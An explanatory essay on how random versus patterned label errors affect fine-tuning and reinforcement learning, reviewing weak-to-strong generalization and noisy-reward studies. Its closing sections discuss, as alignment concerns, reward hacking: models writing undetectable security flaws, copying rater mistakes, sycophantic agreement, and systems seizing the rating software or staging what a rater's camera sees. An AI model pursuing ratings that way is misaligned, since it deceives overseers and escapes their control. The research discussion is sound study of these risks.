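The useful range lies between the two counts. Whatever the misclick rate, the upper end is twice the lower end when *s* = 0.05 and 20 times the lower end when *s* = 0.005. This assumes that the misconceptions concern answers on which the unrelated rival agrees with "true". A developer who wants a wider range has to reduce the patterned errors, because removing misclicks won't widen it.

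Removing only the misclicks can make the result worse. With 100 labels, *s* = 0.05 and 20% misclicks, the odds favor "true" over the rater concept by about 16:1 on average. If a developer cuts the misclicks to 5% but leaves the misconceptions alone, the odds become about 570:1 against "true", because fewer misclicks now mask the misconceptions. It would be better to clean the labels and also use fewer of them. At 5% misclicks, the probability of "true" against both rivals together peaks at about 98%, with about 19 labels, if the log-odds follow their averages.

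### Whether the model has the rater concept at all

The crossover exists only if the rater concept is on the learner's list. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a case where it is missing. The strong model is a mixture of several concepts, and a weaker model supplies labels from the right concept but with added random noise or a systematic bias. The strong model receives *n* of these labels in its prompt and infers which concept they come from. Under the paper's assumptions, the weight on each wrong concept has an upper bound that shrinks exponentially with *n*.

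Bias and noise both slow selection, but neither reverses it. In their bound, doubling the total variance of the noisy labels doubles the number of examples needed, and halving the overlap between the biased weak model and the right concept quadruples that number. There is no crossover because none of the strong model's concepts matches the weak model's bias better than the right concept does.

They illustrate this with a weak model that answers questions in the voice of a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it named John Wayne. Given some of the weak model's answers in its prompt, GPT-3.5 replied in the same voice but correctly named Paul Newman. The examples selected the pirate voice but not the factual mistakes. The result is less reassuring for human labelers, because a pretrained model probably does represent their errors, as Burns and colleagues caution.

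### Do language models add up evidence this way?

There is some evidence that they do when they learn from examples in a prompt. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave models up to 128 questions about what they would say, with answers that fit a persona such as a psychopath. They fitted a formula that adds the evidence from the examples to the prior log-odds. As the formula predicts, the models' answers changed slowly at first, then quickly, and then leveled off. In experiments that also shifted the activations of Llama-3.1-8B directly, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behavior on held-out data.

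The main difference from the idealized learner is that evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples. Bigelow and colleagues model it as growing with *N*^(1−*α*), where *α* is a fitted number between 0 and 1. This would make patterned errors matter even more. If *α* were 0.5, cutting *s* to a tenth would move the crossover to 100 times as many examples, instead of 10 times. Random errors would still increase both counts by the same factor. The persona experiments used only consistent examples, so they don't test the effect of errors.

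*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) varies the noise in the examples. A transformer had to infer from examples in its prompt which family of tasks it faced, and its predictions closely matched those of an ideal Bayesian predictor. Identifying the family took more examples when the examples were noisier.

Fine-tuning is a different process, but it may act on the same quantities. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, pretrained small models on sequences from five random processes, then fine-tuned them on sequences from only one. They inferred each model's prior from how it learned in context. After a certain amount of fine-tuning, which was greater for larger models, the inferred prior shifted abruptly toward that one process. Smaller amounts of fine-tuning changed the prior much more than they changed the models'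 knowledge of each process, which is roughly what "selection" means. These were toy models, though, and the fine-tuning data contained no label errors.

### Choosing examples on which the rivals disagree

With *d* = 0.1, nine in ten labels don't help the learner tell whether the target is "true" or "sounds like a textbook". If a developer picks only answers on which these concepts disagree, such as clumsy true statements and polished false ones, *d* rises to 1 and the learner needs a tenth as many labels. At 20% misclicks, it needs about 8 labels to reach 1,000:1, compared with 83 random ones.

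Cleaning labels helps less than choosing the examples well. Reducing misclicks from 20% to 5% lowers the number of random labels needed from 83 to 26. Even with perfect labels, it takes ten random answers on average to get one that separates the concepts. With well-chosen examples, eight answers would be enough on average to select the concept, even with one label in five wrong.

Choosing which example to label gets harder when there are many rivals. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) describes a simple strategy of always asking for the label that splits the remaining candidates most evenly. As in the earlier example, singling out one of 1,024 candidates takes at least ten error-free labels.

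*Noisy Bayesian Active Learning* (Naghshvar, Javidi and Chaudhuri, 2013) extends the theory to labels with random errors. Its lower bound has one part for finding the right candidate and another for confirming it. The leading term for finding one of 1,024 candidates is about 14 labels when 5% of labels are wrong, 36 at 20% and 344 at 40%. The part for confirming it depends on (1 − 2*e*) × log((1 − *e*)/*e*), which is the evidence per separating label in the calculation above. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) also finds this quantity in the lower bound for binary search with unreliable comparisons.

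Naghshvar and colleagues assume that each request for a label has an independent chance of error, so asking again about the same example helps. When labelers share a misconception, asking again gets the same wrong answer. If the developer picks answers on which "true" and "what these people believe" disagree and sends them to the same labelers, *s* rises to 1, and about three labels are enough to overturn a 1,000:1 prior for "true". Labels for these answers have to come from another source, such as a specialist or a reference book.

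A few such labels can have a large effect. Correcting a patterned error removes one piece of evidence for the rater concept and adds one for "true", so at 5% misclicks it changes the odds by a factor of 19², or 361, in favor of "true". In the set of 200 answers, correcting just five of the ten shared mistakes would balance the evidence, and the prior would then determine which concept is selected. Finding these mistakes is hard because the developer first has to suspect what the labelers get wrong. Uncertainty sampling, which requests labels for the examples a model is least sure about, may miss a misconception that the model reproduces confidently.

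### Where gradient descent differs

The idealized learner counts each label once, but developers fine-tune models by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in many small steps to fit the labels better. Gradient descent often makes several passes over the same labels, and each pass can move the model further toward whatever fits them. If each pass counted as fresh evidence, four passes over 20 labels would have the effect of 80 labels, which is past the crossover at 52. The actual effect also depends on the size of the steps, so the number of labels alone doesn't determine how far the model moves.

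Stopping early works in the other direction by keeping the model closer to where it started. Somerstep and colleagues represent limited training as a pull of strength *η* toward the original model. In their analysis of a biased supervisor, the expected squared error is at least

(1/(1 + *η*))² × (supervisor's squared bias) + (*η*/(1 + *η*))² × (original model's squared bias)

plus another term that is never negative. With *η* = 1, a quarter of each squared bias remains. With *η* = 3, a sixteenth of the supervisor's remains but nine sixteenths of the original model's. Early stopping can therefore limit how much a student overfits to its supervisor's errors, as some experiments find, but it may also leave the target concept only partly selected.

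The calculation also ignores capacity, since it assumes that the learner can adopt either concept equally easily once the evidence favors it. A small model may be unable to represent the labelers' misconceptions, and fine-tuning only a few of its parameters may not let it act on them. In either case the crossover could come much later or not at all. A large model, by contrast, can learn rival concepts missing from the idealized learner's short list, such as "true, except about the Great Wall", which copies a single misconception. With enough passes over the data, it can also memorize individual misclicks, which that learner treats as noise.

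The crossover depends on the model's prior, which nobody can observe directly. At 5% misclicks and *s* = 0.05, the crossover comes after about 17 labels if the prior favors "true" by 10:1, after 52 at 1,000:1, and after 104 at 1,000,000:1. If the prior favors the rater concept from the start, no number of these labels will select "true". Bigelow and colleagues and Arora and colleagues both had to infer priors from the models' behavior, and a prior that fits learning from a prompt may not carry over to fine-tuning. A developer would have to look for the crossover by experiment, training on increasingly large subsets and testing each model on disputed answers that someone more reliable has checked. If accuracy on those answers starts to fall while agreement with the original labelers keeps rising, the subset has probably grown too large for its patterned errors.

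## What random label errors cost

With enough data, image classifiers can tolerate many random label errors, as the calculation would suggest. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added randomly labeled images to correctly labeled ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network still recognized 91% of the test digits with 100 random labels for every correct one. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if all of them had been random. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a larger network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for every correct one.

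This works because the random labels in each training batch push the parameters in different directions and roughly cancel, while the correct ones push the same way and add up. Noise therefore shrinks the useful part of each step but doesn't change its average direction. Larger batches made the networks more robust to noise, and when Rolnick and colleagues simulated an infinitely large batch, extra noise no longer lowered accuracy.

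Averaging needs a lot of data, though. To reach 90% on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels per correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. The total number of labels, including the random ones, grew from 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of 23. The inverse-square rule from the calculation predicts a similar factor of 21.5, the square of 51/11, because the share of reliable labels fell from 1 in 11 to 1 in 51.

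Rolnick and colleagues also biased the wrong labels toward digits that are easy to confuse with the correct one. This did little extra harm as long as the correct label was at least slightly more common than any wrong one. However, these networks had no pretraining, so they had to learn the concepts from the labels. They also always did better with clean labels than with the same number of noisy ones.

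### A decision encoder with 2,818 labels

Khan and Misri (2026) provide a closer case for fine-tuning in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. They studied Laya, a pretrained 395-million-parameter model that reads a message and a question with named options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. It gives each option a probability without writing any text. A language model wrote both the 2,818 training rows, each with a message, a question and an answer, and the 1,065 test items.

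Laya got 69.4% of the test items right before fine-tuning, 74.3% after training on 143 rows and 86.9% after training on the full set. It could already do much of the task, but its accuracy kept rising well past the few dozen labels that might be enough if training only had to select a concept the model already has.

Khan and Misri then corrupted the training labels in two ways. In some runs, they replaced a random share of the labels with another option chosen at random. In another run, they replaced each chosen label with its most confusable alternative, the wrong option that cleanly trained models gave the highest probability. They still chose the rows at random, so only the content of the error was predictable. For the runs with 20% errors, they also estimated how many clean rows would give the same accuracy.

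| Rows | Wrong labels | Points lost | Worth in clean rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,818 | 10%, random option | 0.2 | not estimated |
| 2,818 | 20%, random option | 3.4 | 1,098 |
| 2,818 | 40%, random option | 8.7 | not estimated |
| 2,818 | 20%, most confusable option | 7.4 | 455 |
| 1,413 | 20%, random option | 5.6 | 481 |

The loss at 10% errors is too small to distinguish from zero, but the 95% interval includes losses of up to 1.7 points. At 20%, the full set had 2,270 correct labels but performed only as well as 1,098 clean rows, so each random error canceled the benefit of about two correct labels. Each confusable error canceled the benefit of more than three. Deleting the errors would probably have recovered almost all of the loss, since 2,108 clean rows gave 87.0%.

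One clean row was worth about 2.6 rows with 20% random errors, or 6.2 rows with 20% confusable errors. The two sets with random errors were worth 39% and 34% of their size in clean rows, close to the 36% that the classical factor (1 − 2*e*)² gives, where *e* is the error rate. This match may be luck, because at 40% errors the same factor gives only 113 clean rows, but Laya scored 78.1%, well above the 74.3% it reached with 143 clean rows. The formula assumes two options, and most of Laya's questions had more, so random errors were spread over several wrong answers.

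Confusable errors all point to the same wrong answer, which may explain why they do more than twice as much harm. The plausibility of that answer may also matter in itself, and no run separates the two explanations. Khan and Misri chose the confusable options using the test items, which may exaggerate the difference. Rolnick and colleagues saw little such difference, perhaps because they still spread the errors over several digits and had far more labels per category than Laya's average of 78 rows per option.

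Pretraining seems to have protected Laya against random errors. A simple classifier based on word and character frequencies, trained on the same corrupted labels, lost 6.9 points at 20% random errors and 19.5 at 40%, about twice as much as Laya. With 20% confusable errors, their losses were closer, at 10.1 and 7.4 points. With 10% random errors, Laya's accuracy hardly changed, but its average confidence went from 6.6 points above accuracy to 4.6 points below it. Part of this change may come from the trainer, which also used corrupted labels to adjust the confidence scores.

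To estimate the error rate of the original labels, Khan and Misri had a model from another family label the test items independently. Its labels differed from 3.5% of the originals. On questions with a choice of named options, there were 33 differences, and the second model chose the most confusable alternative in 16 of them, compared with about nine expected by chance. Natural errors may therefore be somewhat closer to the confusable kind. At a rate of 3.5%, interpolation suggests a loss of 0.1 points if the errors are random and 1.3 if they are confusable. The true error rate could be higher, because this comparison misses any mistakes the two models share.

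These exchange rates are rough. Every run with errors used a single random seed, and clean runs on 564 rows differed by 2.3 points between two seeds. The study covers one architecture, and the test items came from the same generator as the training rows. Khan and Misri also warn that human labelers' errors, unlike random ones, depend on the message.

### Errors in the text and errors in the labels

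Wrong labels do much more damage than flawed text. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, Li and Sen (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2 on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They added typos, grammar mistakes or wrong labels at rates of 20%, 30% and 40%. On sentiment, typos and grammar mistakes changed accuracy by less than half a point. Flipping 40% of the labels lowered accuracy from 91% to 76% for GPT-2, from 94% to 85% for Llama-2 and from 94% to 58% for Qwen2, which had scored 70% before any fine-tuning.

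A typo in a review rarely changes whether the review is positive, so the label still supports the right rule, whereas a flipped label supports the opposite rule. The individual figures are erratic, though. Llama-2's sentiment accuracy rose by a point when 30% of the labels were wrong, and its question-answering score was 52 at 30% errors but 74 at 40%. The ranking of the three kinds of error is therefore more believable than the exact harm measured for any of them.

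### Wrong answers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the label is a stored reference answer, and a label error is a wrong reference answer. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program gives a reward of 1 to those that match the reference and 0 to the rest. A common algorithm called GRPO then makes the answers that scored above the average for that problem more likely and the others less likely.

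When training rewards answers that match the label, the model can learn a wrong answer only if it sometimes produces that answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call wrong labels that the model sometimes produces active, and those it never produces inactive. With an inactive error, every answer scores 0, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The model therefore improves less when more labels have inactive errors. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 24.8% on six benchmarks before training. After training on 800 math problems, it averaged 44.5% with 10% inactive errors and 36.1% with 50%.

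When half of the reference answers were wrong, the model's true accuracy on the mislabeled problems at first rose about as fast as on the others, then fell behind. What the model learned from the correct labels evidently carried over to the mislabeled problems. Yang and colleagues used this effect to repair labels during training, replacing a reference answer when the model's most common answer was stable and becoming more frequent. With 50% inactive errors, this raised the average score from 36.1% to 44.9%. Their theory assumes that the model initially gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong label, so the method may not help with a misconception that the model shares.

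### Gains from coin flips

For some models, basing rewards on correct labels hardly seemed to matter. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 math problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
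| Matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching an answer marked as incorrect | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin flip | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards based on coin flips or incorrect answers helped Llama and OLMo models little or made them worse. Shao and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes Python code as it reasons, even though it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and those answers were correct much more often than the rest. Coin-flip rewards eventually raised the share with code to about 96%. Without training, making the model start each answer with a statement that it would use Python raised its accuracy from 49% to 64%. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 37% to 15%.

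Training had therefore selected something the model could already do, but a coin flip contains no information about which answers use code or are correct. Shao and colleagues suggest that the selection came from clipping. This rule in GRPO limits how much one update can change the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). With a limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 50% to 60%, but only from 1% to 1.2%, so habits that are already common can gain the most. Without clipping, performance in their runs rose or fell by chance. The abstract of the ICML conference version of *Spurious Rewards* gives clipping as the explanation.

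Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. In their runs, coin-flip training often helped without clipping and sometimes hurt with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of the tokens, and they estimate that it contributed at least 17 times less to the update than the ordinary part did. They argue that a model benefits if it already answers most of the training problems correctly. A Llama model distilled from a stronger reasoning model improved, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't make similar gains. They also cite a failed replication by Oertell and colleagues (2025), in which random rewards didn't consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

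Which concept gets selected depends on how the training algorithm acts on the model's existing tendencies, and partly on chance. The coin-flip results are good evidence that the model has latent abilities, but they don't show that bad labels can identify a target concept.

Some of the gain may come from memorized answers rather than better reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to contamination, meaning that a model saw benchmark problems in pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes layers in Qwen2.5 through which such training switches the model from reasoning to memorized answers. The Llama model's improvement doesn't rule out memorization, because its base model and its teacher also show contamination on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues found a clear advantage for correct labels on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than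 the models' training data. The other rewards changed accuracy on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

The score before training may also have understated the model's ability. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu include *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al.) in a review of studies whose gains may look large because the model was tested under poor conditions before training. *Spurious Rewards* itself reports that a prompt of meaningless filler text could substantially improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance before training.

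### Rechecking the wrong answers

Another problem with the gain from incorrect answers was that many of those answers were correct. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of the supposedly incorrect answers from *Spurious Rewards* and found that eight were right. Some problems had more than one valid answer, and in others the checking program had failed to recognize equivalent expressions. A fuller check removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

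Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 after training on these wrong answers than after training on clean ones. It did no better than with a reward for format alone, so training on the wrong labels may have selected little more than the format. Given several attempts at each problem, the model solved fewer than before training. Across benchmarks, the loss grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers to 9.8 with 100%. With 50% wrong answers, five modified algorithms still scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than ordinary GRPO trained on clean data.

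These errors are patterned rather than random, because the wrong answers came from the model itself. The model could easily reproduce them, and it earned 149% more reward on them than on correct answers. The rival concept here is "what this model would have answered anyway".

Zhu and Kang also tried random integers as reference answers, and the trained model scored well below the untrained one. With no correct labels in the set, averaging could not recover a correct signal. GRPO may have worsened the result by rescaling rewards within each group, because when only one of 16 answers matches the label by chance, that answer is strongly reinforced.

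Human errors also lowered accuracy. Zhu and Kang examined 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions and matching database queries, and corrected errors in 372 of them. Training on the corrected set instead of the original raised the accuracy of five models by 5.7 to 12.1 points. Both sets had the same number of examples, but the comparison doesn't separate random errors from patterned ones.

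Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that some models tolerate more errors. They replaced some reference answers with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in math and science with up to 70% wrong answers, but Llama models, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, got worse at 50% and above. With 30% wrong answers or fewer, most results stayed close to those with clean labels. Zhu and Kang, by contrast, report measurable losses at 20% to 30% and no safe threshold.

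The two studies may disagree less than it seems, since a loss of two or three points could be described as evidence of either robustness or harm. Rahman and colleagues also kept only problems that the model could sometimes solve. In the same study, training on eight problems often improved Qwen about as much early on as training on 2,048. If so few can be enough, a set of 2,048 with 70% errors still has plenty of correct labels (about 614).

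Llama, by contrast, fitted wrong answers almost as quickly as correct ones, which suggests memorization. Rahman and colleagues changed this by further pretraining Llama3.2-3B on about 52 billion tokens of math text and then fine-tuning it on worked reasoning. After that, it improved even when 70% of the reference answers were wrong.

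## Errors that follow a pattern, and the rater's answer as a rival concept

Random errors mostly increase the number of labels needed to select a concept, but patterned errors can change which concept is selected. The best-known warning about this is point 20 of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "AGI Ruin" (2022), which Eli Tyre quotes in full in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue with John Wentworth from late 2023. According to Yudkowsky, people who rate an AI system's behavior make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best predictor of their ratings must therefore predict the errors too, so it is a concept about the raters rather than about what they want. A system that searched for the highest possible rating would look for cases that the raters overrate. Yudkowsky expects a system that did this perfectly to kill them.

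A commenter on the dialogue gives an example of such an error. If you ask people how much they would spend to save one child from leukemia, most say that no cost is too high, because they want to give the socially acceptable answer. A model fitted to these answers would learn a rule that no hospital could follow.

Yudkowsky describes the rater concept, which is close to the human simulation that worries Christiano, Cotra and Xu. His argument depends on errors, whereas they worry that training could favor human simulation even without errors. Wentworth agrees that raters who knew everything would remove the pressure toward the rater concept, but that training could still select either it or the target concept.

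Wentworth also notes that point 20 applies only to a system that already optimizes hard for human ratings. Whether training on labeled examples produces such a system is a separate question. Researchers can partly test this by measuring how far a model copies the mistakes in its labels.

### A small model in the rater's place

In the founding experiment, Burns and colleagues used small models as supervisors. Their models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 language classification tasks, on chess puzzles, and on reward modeling, which meant predicting which of two chatbot responses a person had preferred.

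Students beat their supervisors by widely varying margins. On the language tasks, the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5. On chess, PGR was close to 0 with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 0.4 when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. On reward modeling, it was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. Some chess students trained on labels from very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model did without any fine-tuning.

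### More labels, more copied errors

With unlimited labels, a student that fitted them perfectly would reproduce its supervisor, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues saw students move toward this in reward modeling, where each label was used only once. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy against the correct labels often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the single pass. These students were still seeing new examples as they got worse, so they were probably learning a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes rather than memorizing repeated examples, as models usually do when they overfit.

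Each label appeared once in training, so the point where accuracy peaked also corresponds to a number of labels. Beyond that number, more labels from the same supervisor made the student less accurate, as the crossover calculation predicts when errors follow a pattern. The correspondence is approximate, because training on a small set from the start could give a different result from stopping partway through a large one.

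Burns and colleagues measured the damage by checking the student's accuracy against correct labels throughout training and comparing its best point with the end. On reward modeling, PGR was about 0.05 higher at the best point than at the end. On the language tasks, it was about 0.15 higher than at the end, and about 0.10 higher than when training stopped at the best match to held-out weak labels. They describe choosing the stopping point with correct labels as cheating, because a developer with those labels could train on them instead. Picking the best of several noisy measurements also slightly exaggerates the gain.

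Students also agreed with their supervisors at a rate that was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy, which is only possible if the two share mistakes. Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the student agrees with it 75% of the time. Even if the student accepted every correct label, the remaining 15 percentage points would have to be shared mistakes, which is more than a third of the supervisor's errors.

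Larger students shared fewer of these mistakes than smaller ones. This surprised Burns and colleagues, because the larger students had more capacity to fit the wrong labels and nothing in their training discouraged it. They suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. If so, a strong student is partly protected from its supervisor's mistakes because they don't match any concept it has.

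### Same accuracy, different errors

To test this idea, Burns and colleagues changed the kind of error while keeping the error rate fixed. They first trained linear probes on a mid-sized model's activations to tell correct answers from wrong ones on SciQ, a set of science questions. The supervisor was a probe that used only some of the activations. The student could use those and more, so it could match the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra ones. The supervisor was trained on 10,000 examples and then labeled 13,000 others for the student. The student was barely more accurate than its supervisor, and the two agreed much more often than the supervisor was right.

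Next, they replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones and flipped a random share of them, so that the labels were exactly as accurate as before. No student could predict these errors, and students became much more accurate than their labels.

The third test combined the two kinds of error. Burns and colleagues added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 of the activations. A student with access to all the activations then recovered roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips. Suppose the supervisor is 80% accurate and randomly flipping 20% of its labels reduces their accuracy to 68%. A student that behaved this way would get back to about 80% but not much further, because it would average out the flips and keep the supervisor's own mistakes. This is the paper's most direct demonstration that a single error rate can include two very different kinds of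 error.

These probes are simple classifiers trained on thousands of labels, so they are weak evidence of how a full model behaves after a few dozen. The fourth test fine-tuned models on the language tasks, using six sets of weak labels with the same error rate. One set came from an ordinary small supervisor, and one had random errors. Another had its errors on the longest examples, and another on the shortest. The last two were based on the confidence of a strong model trained on correct labels. One had its errors on the examples where that model was least confident, and the other on those where it was most confidently correct.

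PGR varied widely across the six sets. Students that learned from the small supervisor often improved for a while and then began to copy its mistakes. When the errors were on the longest examples, the copying started much sooner, because length alone predicts which labels are wrong. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout. The rival concept in the length case is something like "correct, unless the text is long". No rater would believe this, but it fits the labels, so a patterned error can be harmful even when it doesn't reflect anyone's opinion.

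In the last test, Burns and colleagues made the supervisor's verdict trivial to copy by ending every prompt with it, as in "I think this is incorrect", and then asking for the student's own answer. Ordinary fine-tuning gave an average PGR of 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. The students presumably still represented the correct answers as well as before, but repeating the verdict fitted every label. The test was deliberately extreme, but a chatbot that learns to agree with whatever opinion a user has just expressed would be making a similar mistake.

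### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues' most successful remedy on the language tasks was a confidence loss, which trains the student partly on its own answers. A training loss measures how far a model's output is from a target, and ordinary fine-tuning uses the weak label as the target. The confidence loss is equivalent to using a mixture:

target = (1 − *α*) × weak label + *α* × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

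At the start of training *α* is 0, so the student learns only from the labels. Over the first fifth of training, *α* rises to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 90% chance of being correct and a large student gives it 30%, which rounds to 0. With *α* at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.225. This is below the student's own 30%, so training makes the student more confident that the supervisor is wrong.

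With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Students agreed less with their supervisors, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. Stopping at the best moment gained only about 0.05 with this loss, instead of 0.15 without it. In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed with the correct labels more often than with the weak labels it was trained on. It apparently selected the target concept even though another concept fitted its labels better.

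But the method did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning for smaller students, and it helped little or did harm on some tasks where the supervisor was nearly as strong as the student. To set the rounding cutoff, the developer also needs to know roughly how common each answer is. Burns and colleagues choose the cutoff so that half of each batch rounds to 1, which suits balanced two-way questions but not open-ended writing. When the prompt contained the supervisor's verdict, average PGR with the confidence loss fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, with an uncertainty of 0.108.

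That last failure follows from how the method works. Once *α* has risen, the confidence loss strengthens whatever the student already favors. If that is "true", the loss protects it from later mistakes in the labels, but if the student has already learned to repeat the supervisor's answers, the loss strengthens that instead. In a large training set, the first fifth may contain more than enough labels for the student to learn the rater concept instead of "true".

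### Other ways to limit the damage

Burns and colleagues found no significant improvement from dropout or stronger weight decay, two common ways to discourage overfitting, or from a method that allows only small changes to each layer of the model. They also added random errors to the weak labels. In the calculation, misclicks can hide shared misconceptions for a while, and the added errors did make students copy their supervisors less, especially early in training. But the final result didn't improve, perhaps because the errors only delayed the copying.

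Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. These labels should have contained fewer errors, because the supervisor's confidence was usually a good guide to its accuracy. Keeping only these examples helped when the original labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. Selecting by confidence also keeps the supervisor's most confident mistakes and removes many hard examples, so it isn't a clean test of label accuracy.

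A developer who drops the questions that raters get wrong keeps their errors out of the training data but may lose accuracy on questions of that kind. Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy examples with correct labels. On chess, this improved the average score, but on puzzles with a difficulty rating of 2000 or more, the models did no better, or slightly worse, than without fine-tuning. On the language tasks, accuracy generally rose as training sets of the same size included harder examples, although large models often did well with only easy ones.

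For reward modeling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, before training it on preference labels. The text included the bad responses but did not indicate which responses people preferred. This step raised PGR by about 0.1 to 0.2. Combined with stopping training at the best moment, it brought PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4. They suggest that the extra training makes the relevant concept more prominent in the model, so the model has less to learn from the labels.

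Labels with patterned errors can also make the correct concept easier to find. After a model was fine-tuned on weak labels, a linear probe trained on correct labels was 78% accurate, six points better than on the original model. So the model did not lose the target concept while learning to copy mistakes, and correct labels could still recover it.

More recent methods select which weak labels to use. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, train a classifier to recognize questions that the strong model can already answer, and replace the weak labels for those questions with the model's own answers. They report better results than competing methods on three benchmarks. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes networks that use internal activations to predict which weak labels are reliable, and notes that students trained with weak supervision still perform worse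 than models trained on correct labels.

Like the confidence loss, these methods need something in the model that separates correct labels from wrong ones. In the 200-answer example, if the model has learned that the Great Wall isn't visible from the Moon, these methods could correct the raters' labels. If it repeats the popular answer by default, Lang and colleagues' approach could reproduce the raters' mistake. That would be most likely for the misconceptions most common in the model's pretraining text.

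### Why robustness to noise doesn't carry over

Networks can learn from data in which most labels are wrong. In Zack Davis's fictional dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (early 2024), the optimist Simplicia therefore asks the pessimist Doomimir why a few biased human ratings would cause a catastrophe instead of a small loss of performance. Simplicia cites digit experiments by Rolnick and colleagues, where learning succeeded as long as the correct label was slightly more common than any wrong one.

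When raters share a misconception, the wrong label is the most common one for a recognizable group of examples, so averaging favors the wrong answer. One commenter on the dialogue notes that accuracy in the digit experiments fell from nearly 90% to about 50% when the most common wrong label appeared as often as the correct one.

Another comment on *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* explains the difference with two decks of cards, one all zeros and the other all ones. If someone randomly swaps a third of the cards between the decks, the best prediction for every card in the first deck is still zero, which is always right for the original deck. If the swaps follow a fixed order, such as every third card, a predictor learns the order and is right about only two thirds of the original deck, even though the error rate is the same.

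Burns and colleagues' tests support this answer, since students averaged out random flips and kept errors that they could predict. But the answer doesn't show that the result would be catastrophic. A model that copies ten shared mistakes in 200 answers is 95% accurate on answers of the same kind, which is a modest loss. To expect something much worse, one has to believe either that the ratings are far more wrong in other situations or that the model has learned something more general than a list of mistakes, and Wentworth argues for both.

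### Ratings that are far off in some situations

Wentworth tells Tyre that the word "bias" is misleading because it suggests ratings that are slightly off everywhere. An approximation would be fine if it were roughly right in every situation, but human ratings are sometimes extremely far from what people want. In one of Wentworth's milder examples, waiting in line took up about 95% of a theme park visit but only about 30% of the memory of it, so a rating given afterwards would poorly reflect how most of the day felt. People are also bad at predicting what will make them happy, and tend to underestimate how much a long commute will bother them.

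A powerful optimizer makes such gaps matter more because it looks for the situations with the highest ratings, which may be the ones that raters judge least accurately. In an example from a comment on Davis's dialogue, people reward a model for code in which they find no security flaws. Once the model can write flaws that they can't detect, the ratings no longer distinguish safe code from code that only looks safe.

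Burns and colleagues' main results don't test this claim. They tested students on the same kinds of questions used in training and didn't train another system to get high scores from the student, which they list as future work. The evidence is better that models trained on human preferences can acquire odd preferences. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) describes a method that uses language models to propose and test possible biases, which it defines as consistent and undesirable preferences. But a reward model can acquire a bias that the raters didn't have, so finding one doesn't show that patterned errors in the labels caused it.

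### A list of mistakes or a model of the rater

Wentworth also claims that a model may adopt the rating process itself as its goal. Wentworth expects an advanced AI system to represent human happiness reasonably well even without labels, but doesn't expect ratings to make it pursue happiness. Wherever happiness and high ratings conflict during training, pursuing the ratings earns more reward. The target concept is latent, but the labels still select its rival. After training, happiness and high ratings can diverge much further. Wentworth imagines a system that arranges whatever a rater's camera would see, or one that takes over the software that records the ratings.

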